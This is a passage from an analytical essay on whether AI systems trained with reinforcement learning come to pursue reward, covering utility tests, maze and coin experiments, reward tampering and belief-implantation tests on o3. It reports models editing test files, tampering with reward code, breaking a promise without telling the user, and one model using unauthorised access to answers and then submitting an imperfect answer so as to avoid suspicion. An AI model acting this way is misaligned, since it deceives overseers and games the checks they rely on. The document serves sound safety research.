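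*Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) describes work by Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy that treats image classifiers as utility maximisers for which information is costly. The model predicted the performance of 200 classifiers with more than 94% accuracy. Such a model can be useful whether or not classifiers want anything.

A model in which people maximise can make good predictions even if they don't. Armen Alchian had already suggested one reason in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Suppose thousands of travellers leave a city by roads they picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Before long, everyone still driving will be on that road, as if they had planned the trip well. In the same way, the firms that survive in a market are those that made a profit, whether by skill or by luck.

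The replicator equation describes this kind of selection, which can favour only the best of what someone has tried. Alchian emphasised that a firm needs a positive profit to survive, not the highest possible one. His argument supports predictions about which firms will survive a change in conditions, but gives little reason to think that any particular firm maximises.

### Random shoppers with a rational average

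Gary Becker showed in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) that a group can look rational even without selection. Suppose each shopper has £10 and picks at random from the baskets that cost exactly that much. When apples cost £1, a shopper can buy anything from 0 to 10 of them, and the average is 5. When apples cost £2, the range is 0 to 5 and the average is 2.5. Average demand falls as the price rises, as economists expect, although the price affects shoppers only by limiting what they can afford.

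The average basket also passes Afriat's test. Random shoppers spend half their money on each good on average, whatever the prices, as would someone who maximised the number of apples multiplied by the number of loaves. If Choi and colleagues' simulated choosers had all faced the same 25 budgets, their average choices would have scored very close to 1, even though their individual scores averaged 0.659. An economist who saw only the totals would find a well-behaved utility function that fits them, even though no individual shopper was maximising it.

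### Markets of random traders

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) ran a similar test on a whole market. They used a double auction, in which buyers and sellers can make offers at any time and a trade happens when a bid meets an asking price. According to Ladley's review of this research, they compared groups of 12 human traders, all graduate business students, with groups of programs that made random offers. In one version, the programs could offer any price. In the other, buyers could not bid more than the good was worth to them, and sellers could not ask for less than it cost them.

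Allocative efficiency is the total gain from trade as a share of the largest possible gain. With the constraint on offers, random programs achieved close to 100%, about the same as human traders. A small example helps explain why. Suppose the good is worth £10 to one buyer and £6 to another, and costs one seller £2 and another £7. The largest possible gain is £8, from a single trade between the £10 buyer and the £2 seller. If the £10 buyer instead buys from the £7 seller, and the £6 buyer from the £2 seller, the trades gain £3 and £4. The total of £7 is still 88% of the maximum. The constraint rules out the only trade that would lose money, in which the £6 buyer buys from the £7 seller.

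Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency comes largely from the market's structure, and that irrational individuals can produce aggregate rationality. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that the constraint against trading at a loss belongs to the traders, not the market. A real auction house can stop people from bidding money they don't have, but it doesn't know what the good is worth to them and has no reason to stop them from overpaying. A trader who never accepts a loss is rational in a limited sense, and without this constraint the random programs did not reach efficient outcomes.

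They also dispute the claim that prices settled near the level where supply equals demand. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with random programs, 1.70 with people, and 1.74 with programs that learned from earlier offers which prices others were likely to accept. In *Importance of Being Intelligent* (2022), Sunder himself writes that some market outcomes are robust to traders' intelligence while others are sensitive to it.

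The objection about the constraint seems correct, so "zero intelligence" was an exaggeration. But refusing to trade at a loss is far from maximising profit. Gode and Sunder's result still shows that a market can realise nearly all the possible gains from trade without any trader trying to maximise its own profit.

### Maximisers with an inconsistent total

Aggregation can also hide rationality. Suppose Ann and Ben each have £10 a week and face the same prices as the inconsistent shopper.

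| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 apples, 5 loaves | 3 apples, 4 loaves |
| Ben | 4 apples, 3 loaves | 5 apples, 0 loaves |
| Average | 2 apples, 4 loaves | 4 apples, 2 loaves |

Ann is consistent. She could have bought her first basket again in week 2, but her second basket would have cost £11 in week 1, which was over her budget, so her choices reveal only that she prefers the second. Ben could have bought his second basket in week 1, but his first would have cost £11 in week 2, so his choices reveal only that he prefers the first. By Afriat's theorem, each of them could be maximising an ordinary utility function. Yet their average baskets are exactly those of the inconsistent shopper, with a CCEI of 0.8.

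In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that this problem is very general. Even if everyone in an economy maximises utility, the total amount of each good that people want, minus what they already have, can respond to prices in almost any way if there are enough people. The main restrictions are that these totals change continuously with prices, depend only on relative prices, and add up to zero in value, because people pay for what they want with what they sell.

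Whether a group's combined choices fit a utility function is weak evidence of whether its individual members maximise one. Similarly, if researchers average a language model's answers, and those answers come from several personas with different preferences, the average may not match any persona's preferences.

### Utility tests on language models

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5 the kind of budget test that economists give to people. The model made 25 decisions in each of four areas: risk, timing, sharing with others and food. Andrews reports that its average CCEI was above 0.997 in every area, compared with 0.881 for the Dutch adults, although the tasks were not identical. But a one-line program that always spends half its budget on each good would score a perfect 1, so this result doesn't show that GPT-3.5 weighed its options.

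Such scores also depend on the prompt. Andrews cites a finding that telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices substantially less consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes results from this literature as "prompt-, model-, version-, and domain-sensitive".

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked about a much wider range of outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They asked each question several times with the options in both orders, and combined the answers into a probability. Then they fitted a utility model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and some random variation σ²:

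P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time.

Such a utility function predicted the choices of larger language models more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If each preference were random, 25% of triples would contain a cycle. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as expected-utility theory requires.

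These answers were about hypothetical events, so Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the utilities predicted answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time. This suggests that the fitted utilities capture something real but often fail to predict a model's answers when the format changes.

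Averaging over the order of the options can hide a model's tendency to choose by position. A model that always picks the first option will choose each outcome half the time, so the method records it as indifferent between the two, even though its answer depended entirely on the order.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test. They took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote three less desirable and three more desirable versions of each by changing a single property. After checks, they had 100 sets of versions. They asked models to choose between every version and 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model with coherent preferences should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one when the alternative is the same.

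On average, only 59.5% of the ladders' results kept this order all the way up, and the best model reached 80.1%. The models understood the ladders well enough to pick the better of two versions 97.3% of the time in direct comparisons. Yet a model might prefer version 5 to version 4 and still choose version 5 less often than version 4 when the alternative was some third outcome.

Size didn't reliably help, since GPT-5.4 Mini kept the order more often than the full GPT-5.4, whether or not the models could reason before answering. Reasoning made a clearer difference within this family, raising Mini's score from 54.1% to 74.3% and the full model's from 41.3% to 58.6%. The convergent rationality thesis would lead us to expect coherence to grow with capability, and these results weaken the case that it does. However, the smaller models may have learned from larger ones, which makes the effect of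 size hard to isolate.

The measure used by Ajayi and colleagues can both understate and overstate coherence. It counts a single small dip anywhere on a ladder as a failure, so it treats a nearly coherent model like a badly incoherent one. A smooth rising curve in fact fitted most of the results closely. On the other hand, a model that chose the ladder's outcome every time, ignoring how strong the version was, would get a perfect score. The highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, had unusually flat curves, so this may explain part of its score.

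Together, the two studies suggest that a utility function is a fair approximation to many of these models' stated preferences, but doesn't match them in detail. Neither study establishes that a model's actions follow the same utilities. The tests also leave out the independence condition, an important part of expected-utility theory, so someone can violate it and still pass Afriat's test. Andrews found no studies that had used the strictest available method to test whether a language model's choices under uncertainty fit a single set of beliefs and a single utility function together.

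### What lies behind coherent choices

If choices pass a demanding test of coherence, we can use the fitted utility function to predict similar choices, at least while the process that produces them stays the same. We learn much less about that process, because comparing every option, habitually spending half the budget on each of two goods, and looking up memorised answers can all produce the same perfect score.

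Even the direction of the agent's preferences is uncertain without further assumptions. Researchers often model an imperfect chooser with softmax, in which β again sets how strongly the chooser favours the better option:

probability of choosing c ∝ e^(β × expected utility of c)

Changing the sign of both β and the utilities leaves every probability the same. An agent that usually picks what it likes therefore behaves exactly like one with the opposite tastes that usually picks what it dislikes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simpler explanations doesn't remove this kind of ambiguity. With people, we rule out the second reading because of what we know about them from other sources. We know much less about AI systems, though it still wouldn't be natural to guess first that one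 usually picks what it dislikes.

A model's choices may also be coherent simply because its developers trained it to be consistent. Andrews proposes that developers could penalise a model during training for violating conditions such as GARP. If the penalty worked, the model's choices would fit a utility function, but the penalty wouldn't determine which one. Andrews stresses that the function could be terrible.

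A fitted utility function also doesn't have to involve reward. A model could rank Mazeika and colleagues' parrots, property rights and paintings with perfect consistency without giving any weight to the reward used to train it.

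## Experiments on what trained AI agents pursue

An agent that pursues task completion and one that pursues reward usually behave alike in training, so experimenters have to create situations where the two goals lead to different actions. They have moved the object that gave reward in training, let a model edit the code that computes its reward, and given a model different information about its grader.

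Training scores are little help in working out what an agent pursues, even when the agent is fairly simple. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained agents to survive on a large grid with predators and scattered patches of food that grow back slowly. The agents' scores showed that they had learned to survive, but not how. The researchers analysed tens of thousands of steps of movement and found that an agent in a new arena first looped out from its starting point and back, then mostly travelled directly between patches it had already found. It preferred patches that it had visited recently and that had yielded more food. In some runs, agents also preferred patches where they were less sure of their own position, so the same task could produce different preferences.

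The researchers could also predict from an agent's internal states where it would be 50 to 100 steps later, which they interpret as a sign of planning. They had trained the agents with PPO, one of the model-free methods to which Turner limits his argument, and had not separately trained them to plan. A model-free method may therefore produce an agent that plans. But an agent with very regular habits would also be predictable that far ahead, and planning to reach food is different from planning to get reward.

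### The coin and the mazes

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described the best-known case of an agent learning the wrong goal. They trained an agent on a platform game that rewarded it for collecting a coin. OpenAI notes in its summary of later research on reward-seeking that the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right, often straight past it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent remains competent in the new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

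Running past the coin earned no reward, so the agent was not pursuing reward. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that training with reward always produces an agent that pursues reward. However, the agent saw only images of the game and had no way to learn that a reward signal existed, so it could hardly have developed beliefs about a grader.

Brown and Young (2026) studied such failures much more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents saw pictures of small mazes, earned +1 for reaching a goal object such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for each step that did not reach it. The 12 possible goals combined three colours with four shapes. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of every agent on each of eight red or black goals, which gave them 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two.

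They then put each agent in mazes that contained two objects and counted how often it reached each one first. Including one new colour and two new shapes, there were 24 objects, which made 276 pairs, and each agent got 100 attempts at every pair. For example, an agent trained to reach red crosses might have to choose between a red ring and a blue cross.

Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour. Crosses attracted the agents most and black attracted them least. Reward can't explain the preference for shape over colour, because an agent that always found its reward at a red cross could have earned just as much by seeking red things as by seeking crosses. Brown and Young point to earlier findings that this type of neural network tends to rely on shape. What the agents came to pursue therefore depended both on what earned reward and on which features their networks picked up most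 readily.

Their choices were also fairly coherent. Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that the chance of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Brown and Young fitted a score for each object to the agents' choices in three-quarters of the pairs, then used the scores to predict choices in the rest. If A scores 1 more than B, and B scores 1 more than C, an agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, although training had not required the agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects. These agents had something close to a utility function over colours and shapes.

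### Goals left over from earlier training

After training on one goal and then a second, the agent was still drawn to features of the first goal, even when the second goal didn't share them. If the two goals did share a feature, the agent came to value that feature more strongly and learned to value the new feature much less. Reversing the order of two such goals could significantly change the agent's final preferences.

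A simplified version of Brown and Young's explanation uses the same kind of update as the REINFORCE example. Suppose that an agent has one value for each feature, and that its chance *p* of reaching an object depends on the sum of that object's two values:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(value of shape + value of colour)))

Following the slope of *p* raises each of the two values in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). When both values start at 0, *p* is 0.5 and each value rises at a rate of 0.25. If earlier training on red crosses has raised the value of crosses to 3, *p* is already 0.95 when training on black crosses starts, and the value of black rises at a rate of only 0.045, less than a fifth as fast. The agent already reaches black crosses because they are crosses, so valuing black would gain it little extra reward. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking".

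Brown and Young's full method tracks a few such values through every stage of training. They tested it on 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It predicted the agents' preferences well, even for types of training history that they had not used to fit it.

The maze experiments show that reward can shape an agent's lasting goals without becoming a goal itself. They also show that the final stage of training alone doesn't determine what an agent pursues, which matters for language models because developers train them in several stages. But like the coin agent, the maze agents knew nothing about reward, so these experiments don't show whether an agent that knows about reward will start to pursue it.

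### A chance to rewrite the reward

Language models learn what reward functions are from the text they train on. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model would rewrite its own reward function. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, they trained versions of the company's model Claude in a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. The early ones rewarded flattery of a user's political views, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. In the final environment, the model could edit the code that computed its reward.

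By Turner's count, Claude modified its reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials. He sees this as support for his view, since a model that pursued reward above all should have done so far more often.

The study tested whether a model that had learned milder forms of cheating would go on to tamper with its reward, and the model hardly ever did. The study did not test whether the model chose its other actions because they would earn reward, which Turner also counts as reward optimisation. A model that cared about its score might still not tamper, because it might not think of editing the code or might expect someone to notice. A low rate in one test also does not mean that the rate would stay low in training. If tampering earned the highest reward and training continued in that environment, each rare success would make tampering more likely.

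### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues take a different approach that doesn't require the model to tamper with anything. If a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, changing those beliefs should change its behaviour.

The obvious way to change a model's beliefs about what the grader prefers is to state the grader's preferences in the prompt, but this can go badly wrong. In one case, a model had to choose between its users' preference and the grader's, and it chose the users' because it expected graders to reward that choice. It therefore looked loyal to users while reasoning about the grader. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also treated a conflict between the two preferences as a test and wrote the code that users would want. Højmark and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often it happens.

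The researchers therefore instilled the beliefs through further training. One comparison was between two ways to build a list in the programming language Python, a compact expression called a list comprehension and an ordinary loop. Neither is more correct than the other, so a model has no strong reason to prefer one. The test had four steps.

1. The researchers wrote a description of a world in which OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to comprehensions, while users prefer loops.
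2. A language model expanded this into thousands of invented news articles, memos, papers and other documents, with about 4,600 on each party's preference.
3. One copy of the model being tested trained on these documents. A second copy trained on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies did the same programming tasks, and the researchers counted how often each one used comprehensions.

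If the first copy uses comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 10%, both are following the grader. If the percentages are reversed, both are following the users.

The documents describe what graders and users prefer, but they never describe how AI models respond. If they did, a model might write comprehensions only because it had read that models do.

Early trials showed why the documents need to give a second party the opposite preference. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European Union law favours comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it started using comprehensions. A model that learns only what its grader likes may similarly assume that users like the same thing, and change its code to please them.

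### What the gap measures

The researchers report the difference between the two copies in log-odds. A change from 50% to 60% in how often a model uses comprehensions is 0.4, and a change from 98% to 99% is 0.7. The measure therefore doesn't shrink towards zero just because a model already uses the feature nearly all the time.

In a simplified version of the test, learning the grader's preference shifts the log-odds by *g* towards what the grader wants, and learning the users' preference shifts them by *u* towards what users want. The first copy's log-odds of using comprehensions then change by *g* − *u*, and the second copy's by *u* − *g*. The gap between the copies is:

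gap = 2 × (g − u)

A positive gap therefore means that the grader has more influence than the users, though the users may still have some. A gap of zero could come from a model that ignores both or one that weights them equally.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. The version trained to please the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when they suited the grader but not users than when they suited users but not the grader.

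The version trained to please users did worse, leaning slightly towards the grader on the three other sets of tasks when the two conflicted. Højmark and colleagues think this is because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this version had learned its new preference less thoroughly than the others had learned theirs. It had still moved towards users compared with the original. The method therefore seems more reliable for detecting a change in a model than for establishing which party it favours overall. Differences in how convincing the documents are could bias a single gap, but they can't easily explain why the gap changes between versions of a model given the same documents.

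### The grader's growing influence in o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points during reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities. They used three style choices: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether code should handle errors or stop on them. They also compared every pairing of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law). Each comparison needed two copies, so they fine-tuned 36 models for each version of o3.

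Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose during the run, whichever of the three other parties the grader was set against. In each case, the estimated probability that the gap had increased between the earliest and latest versions rounded to 1.000. The rise was large on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises. It was smaller, and the evidence was mixed, on longer programming exercises and on tasks that included an ethical dilemma.

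In the control pairings, which left out the grader, the gaps stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This suggests that o3 hadn't simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

However, later versions may have remembered the documents better, and the controls don't fully rule out this explanation. Suppose better memory doubles every party's influence. The gap between the grader and users then doubles if the grader already had more influence, but the gap between users and the leadership stays at zero if their influence was equal. Højmark and colleagues examined better learning of the documents and longer reasoning separately, and found that neither could adequately account for the rise. The controls support that conclusion but don't establish it on their own.

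### Breaking a promise

The researchers also tested a choice with moral weight, since hardly anyone cares about quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but its coding task then turned out to require that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks no matter what and a leadership that insists on honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership insists on completing tasks no matter what.

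| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. In one example, it recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure whether or not the task gets done. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests, which would fail unless it edited the file. So it made the promise, broke it, and didn't tell the user.

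The late version's rate of 87% was close to its rate before reading any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore changed its behaviour very little, as we would expect if it had already assumed this. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the models more honest in general, which is another reason to compare the two copies with each other and not with the original model.

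The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies figures in a report to a regulator. The late version again responded much more strongly than the early one to what it believed the grader wanted. This makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to the promise task, though in both tasks honesty conflicts with getting the work done.

### After training on exploitable tests

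If reward-seeking is a general tendency, models that have learned to cheat on their tests might show more of it. Redwood Research supplied two such models, one based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Redwood had trained them on programming tasks where any solution that passed the tests earned reward, and both had learned to edit the test files.

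Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the originals on short Python tasks where the models chose between comprehensions and loops. Averaged over the three parties set against the grader, the difference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly.

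The documents never mentioned editing test files, so a model that had learned only that trick would not be expected to change how it writes lists. The result suggests that training on exploitable tests taught gpt-oss-120b to pursue more generally what its grader favours. Turner is right that specification gaming differs from reward-seeking, but here training that rewarded specification gaming seems to have increased reward-seeking.

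Kimi's smaller response is harder to interpret. The documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, and a model from another company has less reason to treat them as its own. On the promise task, Kimi's gaps were sometimes negative and very uncertain, mainly because one of the three style features almost never appeared in its outputs.

### Limits of the belief test

The versions of o3 had no safety training, so they don't show how a released model would behave. Højmark and colleagues argue that safety training might not remove the problem. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets the same reward as a model with the goals its developers intended, so training has no behaviour to penalise. When a reward-seeker is penalised for misbehaving, it may learn only that the grader penalises that behaviour in that situation. This argument is plausible, but the experiments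 didn't compare versions with and without safety training.

The rising trend comes from a single run of one model. It is consistent with the argument in *Physics of RL* that varied training can favour reward-seeking, but the study did not vary how many kinds of task o3 trained on.

The test also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for itself or only as a means to something else, which may matter a lot for safety. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, from the team behind the test, lists whether reward-seeking models are harder to align as an open question. The strongest reason to think they are applies to models that please their overseers now in order to do something else later.

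A model can still recognise the test when a belief is trained into it, though less easily than when the belief is stated in the prompt. The researchers searched the models' outputs and found no clear sign that the models doubted the invented facts. More capable models might notice that someone has altered their beliefs and hide their preferences. In a discussion of the study, a commenter asked whether the method works partly because no developer yet uses it to decide which behaviour to reward. If developers did, a model might learn to pass the test while still caring about its grader.

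Most of the tasks were short, and models sometimes failed to use what they had learned from the documents. They might fail more often in complex environments. A small gap could then mean either that the model isn't a reward-seeker or that it didn't recall the grader's supposed preference while working.

### The attempt on Olmo 3

This ambiguity affects the only known attempt to repeat the result on an open model. In December 2026, vigji tried it with Olmo 3 while taking ARENA, a course in AI safety research. Olmo 3 suits this test because its developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers.

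vigji taught these versions, through synthetic documents, what the grader likes and what another party, such as users or the law, likes. The aim was to see whether reinforcement learning had made Olmo more inclined to please the grader. It had not, and vigji has published the code, the documents and all the test results so that others can check them.

One possible explanation is that Olmo's training doesn't produce reward-seeking. Its tasks may have offered few opportunities to gain by thinking about the grader, or the training may have ended before that habit could spread. Olmo also had a different starting point. Before reinforcement learning, it had learned from example answers and then from pairs of better and worse answers, which may have established a habit of serving the user that reinforcement learning didn't displace.

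The other possibility is that the test missed an effect that was there. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training methods many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model may only mean that the set-up needs more work. Training a version of Olmo to please its grader, as they did with gpt-oss-120b, could show whether the same documents reveal that aim in Olmo.

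Reinforcement learning made Olmo remark more often that someone may be testing it. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured the rate of such remarks across versions of the model. The rate was about 1% in the first stage of training, rose when the model learned from example answers, collapsed when it learned from pairs of answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning on the same data roughly doubled the rate.

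This doesn't contradict vigji, because recognising a test is different from wanting to please whoever marks it. But it makes one simple explanation less likely, namely that Olmo's reinforcement learning was too weak to affect the model's reasoning about evaluation at all.

The negative result counts against the idea that this kind of training always increases reward-seeking. It gives much less reason to doubt the o3 result, which came from a different model and training run.

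### How close this comes to Turner's criteria

Turner has set out what it would take to refute his prediction that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimiser. A published result would have to show a trained system that meets three conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it prefers more reward without completing the task to completing the task without more reward, over 70% of the time and across diverse tasks.
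- The preference arose from standard reinforcement learning, and not from instructions to maximise reward or from training on examples of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task. This is above 70%, but it doesn't meet the first condition, because breaking the promise was also how the model completed the task. The model came closer to meeting it when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task done. It then broke the promise only 9% of the time, so it usually gave up completing the task for what it thought would earn reward. However, an honest model would have done the same, and two tasks about honesty are not a diverse set. The tests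 of coding style don't offer the choice that Turner requires, because the model completes the task whichever style it chooses.

o3 comes closest to meeting the second condition. Its sensitivity to the grader grew during a real run of reinforcement learning, and the invented documents gave it beliefs without showing it how to act on them. Someone could object that training isn't standard if it leaves out safety training. The versions of gpt-oss-120b that Højmark and colleagues trained to please particular parties clearly fail this condition, since they learned from examples of that behaviour.

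In these experiments, o3 most clearly fails the third condition. It gave the grader what it believed the grader would reward and did not try to change how the grader worked. Even its broken promise wasn't an attempt to deceive the grader, which the documents describe as rewarding completion at all costs. Redwood's models arguably meet the third condition, because they edited the test files that determined their reward. But Højmark and colleagues did not give them a series of choices between reward and the task, so we don't know whether they meet the first. In the 2024 study, Claude met the third condition in eight trials but did not come close to meeting the first.

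None of these experiments refutes Turner's prediction, but his criteria leave out models like the late version of o3. It acted on its beliefs about reward, sometimes against what it believed its developers wanted, without tampering with anything.

Turner also predicts that even if someone finds a reward optimiser, reinforcement learning alone won't explain it, since the model may be imitating the reward-obsessed AIs described in its training data. To refute this prediction, researchers would have to find the same behaviour in a model trained without text about AI, show that it persists after they remove the stereotype, or trace it convincingly to reinforcement learning alone. The growth in o3's sensitivity suggests that reinforcement learning contributed, because all four versions come from the same run. But it may have strengthened a role that o3 had already learned from text about AI, and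 the experiment wasn't designed to distinguish that from reinforcement learning producing the behaviour by itself.

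## What records of frontier models show

Højmark and colleagues had to train dozens of copies of o3 on invented documents to find out whether it followed its grader. Developers and outside evaluators also publish many reports on new models, samples of written reasoning and accounts of incidents, though nobody collected these to identify a motive. These records cover many more situations than any one experiment, and some describe models that people actually use. But they rarely include a controlled comparison, so a record is usually consistent with several motives.

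### Glimpses in system cards

Højmark and colleagues draw on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. The card describes how snapshots of the model from early in training speculated, without any special prompting, about what a hypothetical grader would check, then tailored their answers to satisfy it.

A reward-seeking model would consider what the grader is likely to check. A model whose goal is to help the user might do the same, using those likely checks as a guide to what a good answer contains.

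Anthropic also monitored the network's internal activity instead of its text, and found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Awareness of a grader does not establish a motive to score well, since a student can know that an examiner will read an essay without writing it for the marks.

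A later model, Claude Fable 5, represented environments that were easy to exploit differently from harder ones, and the difference grew during training. Anthropic also intervened on the model's internal activity, pushing it away from the model's representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This is better evidence than any transcript because it shows that the representation affected what the model did. It still doesn't settle the motive, since a model whose only goal was to complete its tasks might also earn less if it could no longer work out what the tests required.

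According to the system card for Claude Mythos, the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Højmark and colleagues cite this as a single documented case and give no rate for the behaviour.

An agent that cared only about its immediate score would have submitted the perfect answer. But if someone may check, an imperfect answer can have a higher expected score. Suppose a perfect answer scores 1 and has a 30% chance of prompting a check that reduces the score to 0, while an imperfect answer scores 0.9 and has a 5% chance. The expected scores are 0.70 and about 0.86. The case therefore fits a model that maximises its expected score, but it also fits one that wants to avoid being retrained, or one that is continuing a familiar kind of story in which a cheat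 hides the evidence. The stated reason makes an honest mistake unlikely, but doesn't help us choose among these three explanations.

### Reasoning about graders in o3

The most detailed record of this kind is from OpenAI. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies how o3's written reasoning changed during capability training, before any safety training. The paper uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario the model has been given. For example, a model that has failed to fix a bug might reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code.

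Such reasoning became more common during training, both in alignment tests and in difficult engineering tasks. A narrower kind, statements that the model may be in an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in the alignment tests and stayed at zero in the engineering tasks. The training included no alignment tests. When asked directly, o3 was not much better than before at telling real use from testing, so it seems mainly to have become more likely to raise the question.

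In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The increase wasn't unique to o3, since more recent training runs at OpenAI have shown similar ones.

The incentives in a scenario can also affect how often a model reasons about being evaluated. In one version of a test, the researchers told the model that scoring above a certain threshold on a set of questions would block its deployment. In another, they said scoring below the threshold would block it. Reasoning about evaluation increased over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose. A single figure for the rate of such reasoning is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the scenario.

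Much of this reasoning is consistent with reward-seeking. In one sample, the model tried to work out which answer would "maximize final reward". But Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training environments during the same period. They describe metagaming as useful for many purposes and harmless in itself, and say it may be hard to tell whether a model values reward as an end or as a means.

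*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a related post, reports that almost any interaction with this version of o3 sets off long reasoning about what the environment is really for. This reasoning covers what the overseers want the model to think they want, and so on through several layers, in a way that "permits nearly any interpretation".

### When the reasoning is mistaken or doesn't match the action

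A model can reason about its grader and be wrong about what it rewards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that correctly recognises an alignment test but concludes that the test rewards obeying every instruction, when the right response is to refuse a dangerous one. A model that makes this mistake could seek reward and still earn less of it than a model that never thought about graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give examples of such errors but don't report an overall rate.

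Even deciding what counts as a mistake can be difficult. METR, which evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes realised it was in an evaluation but attributed it to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya reply that the model may not have been wrong, because it seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. During training, o3 also came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be overseeing it. Spotting these terms took extensive reading by hand, and an automatic search for "grader" would have missed them.

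The study also gives no overall rate for how often reasoning fails to match action, but in one of its tests the two changed differently during training. The model answers a private survey that will help decide what it may do in a later deployment. A safety board then asks for a copy and will refuse the upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking, which gives the model an incentive to change them. As training went on, o3 reasoned more about oversight and considered a wider range of ideas about what was being rewarded, but its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated and ended close to where it began.

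Højmark and colleagues designed tests to bring out reward-seeking. On these tests, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So each version took such an action without writing about the grader in at least 7% of transcripts. The share is higher if some transcripts that mentioned the grader did not end in an action aimed at it.

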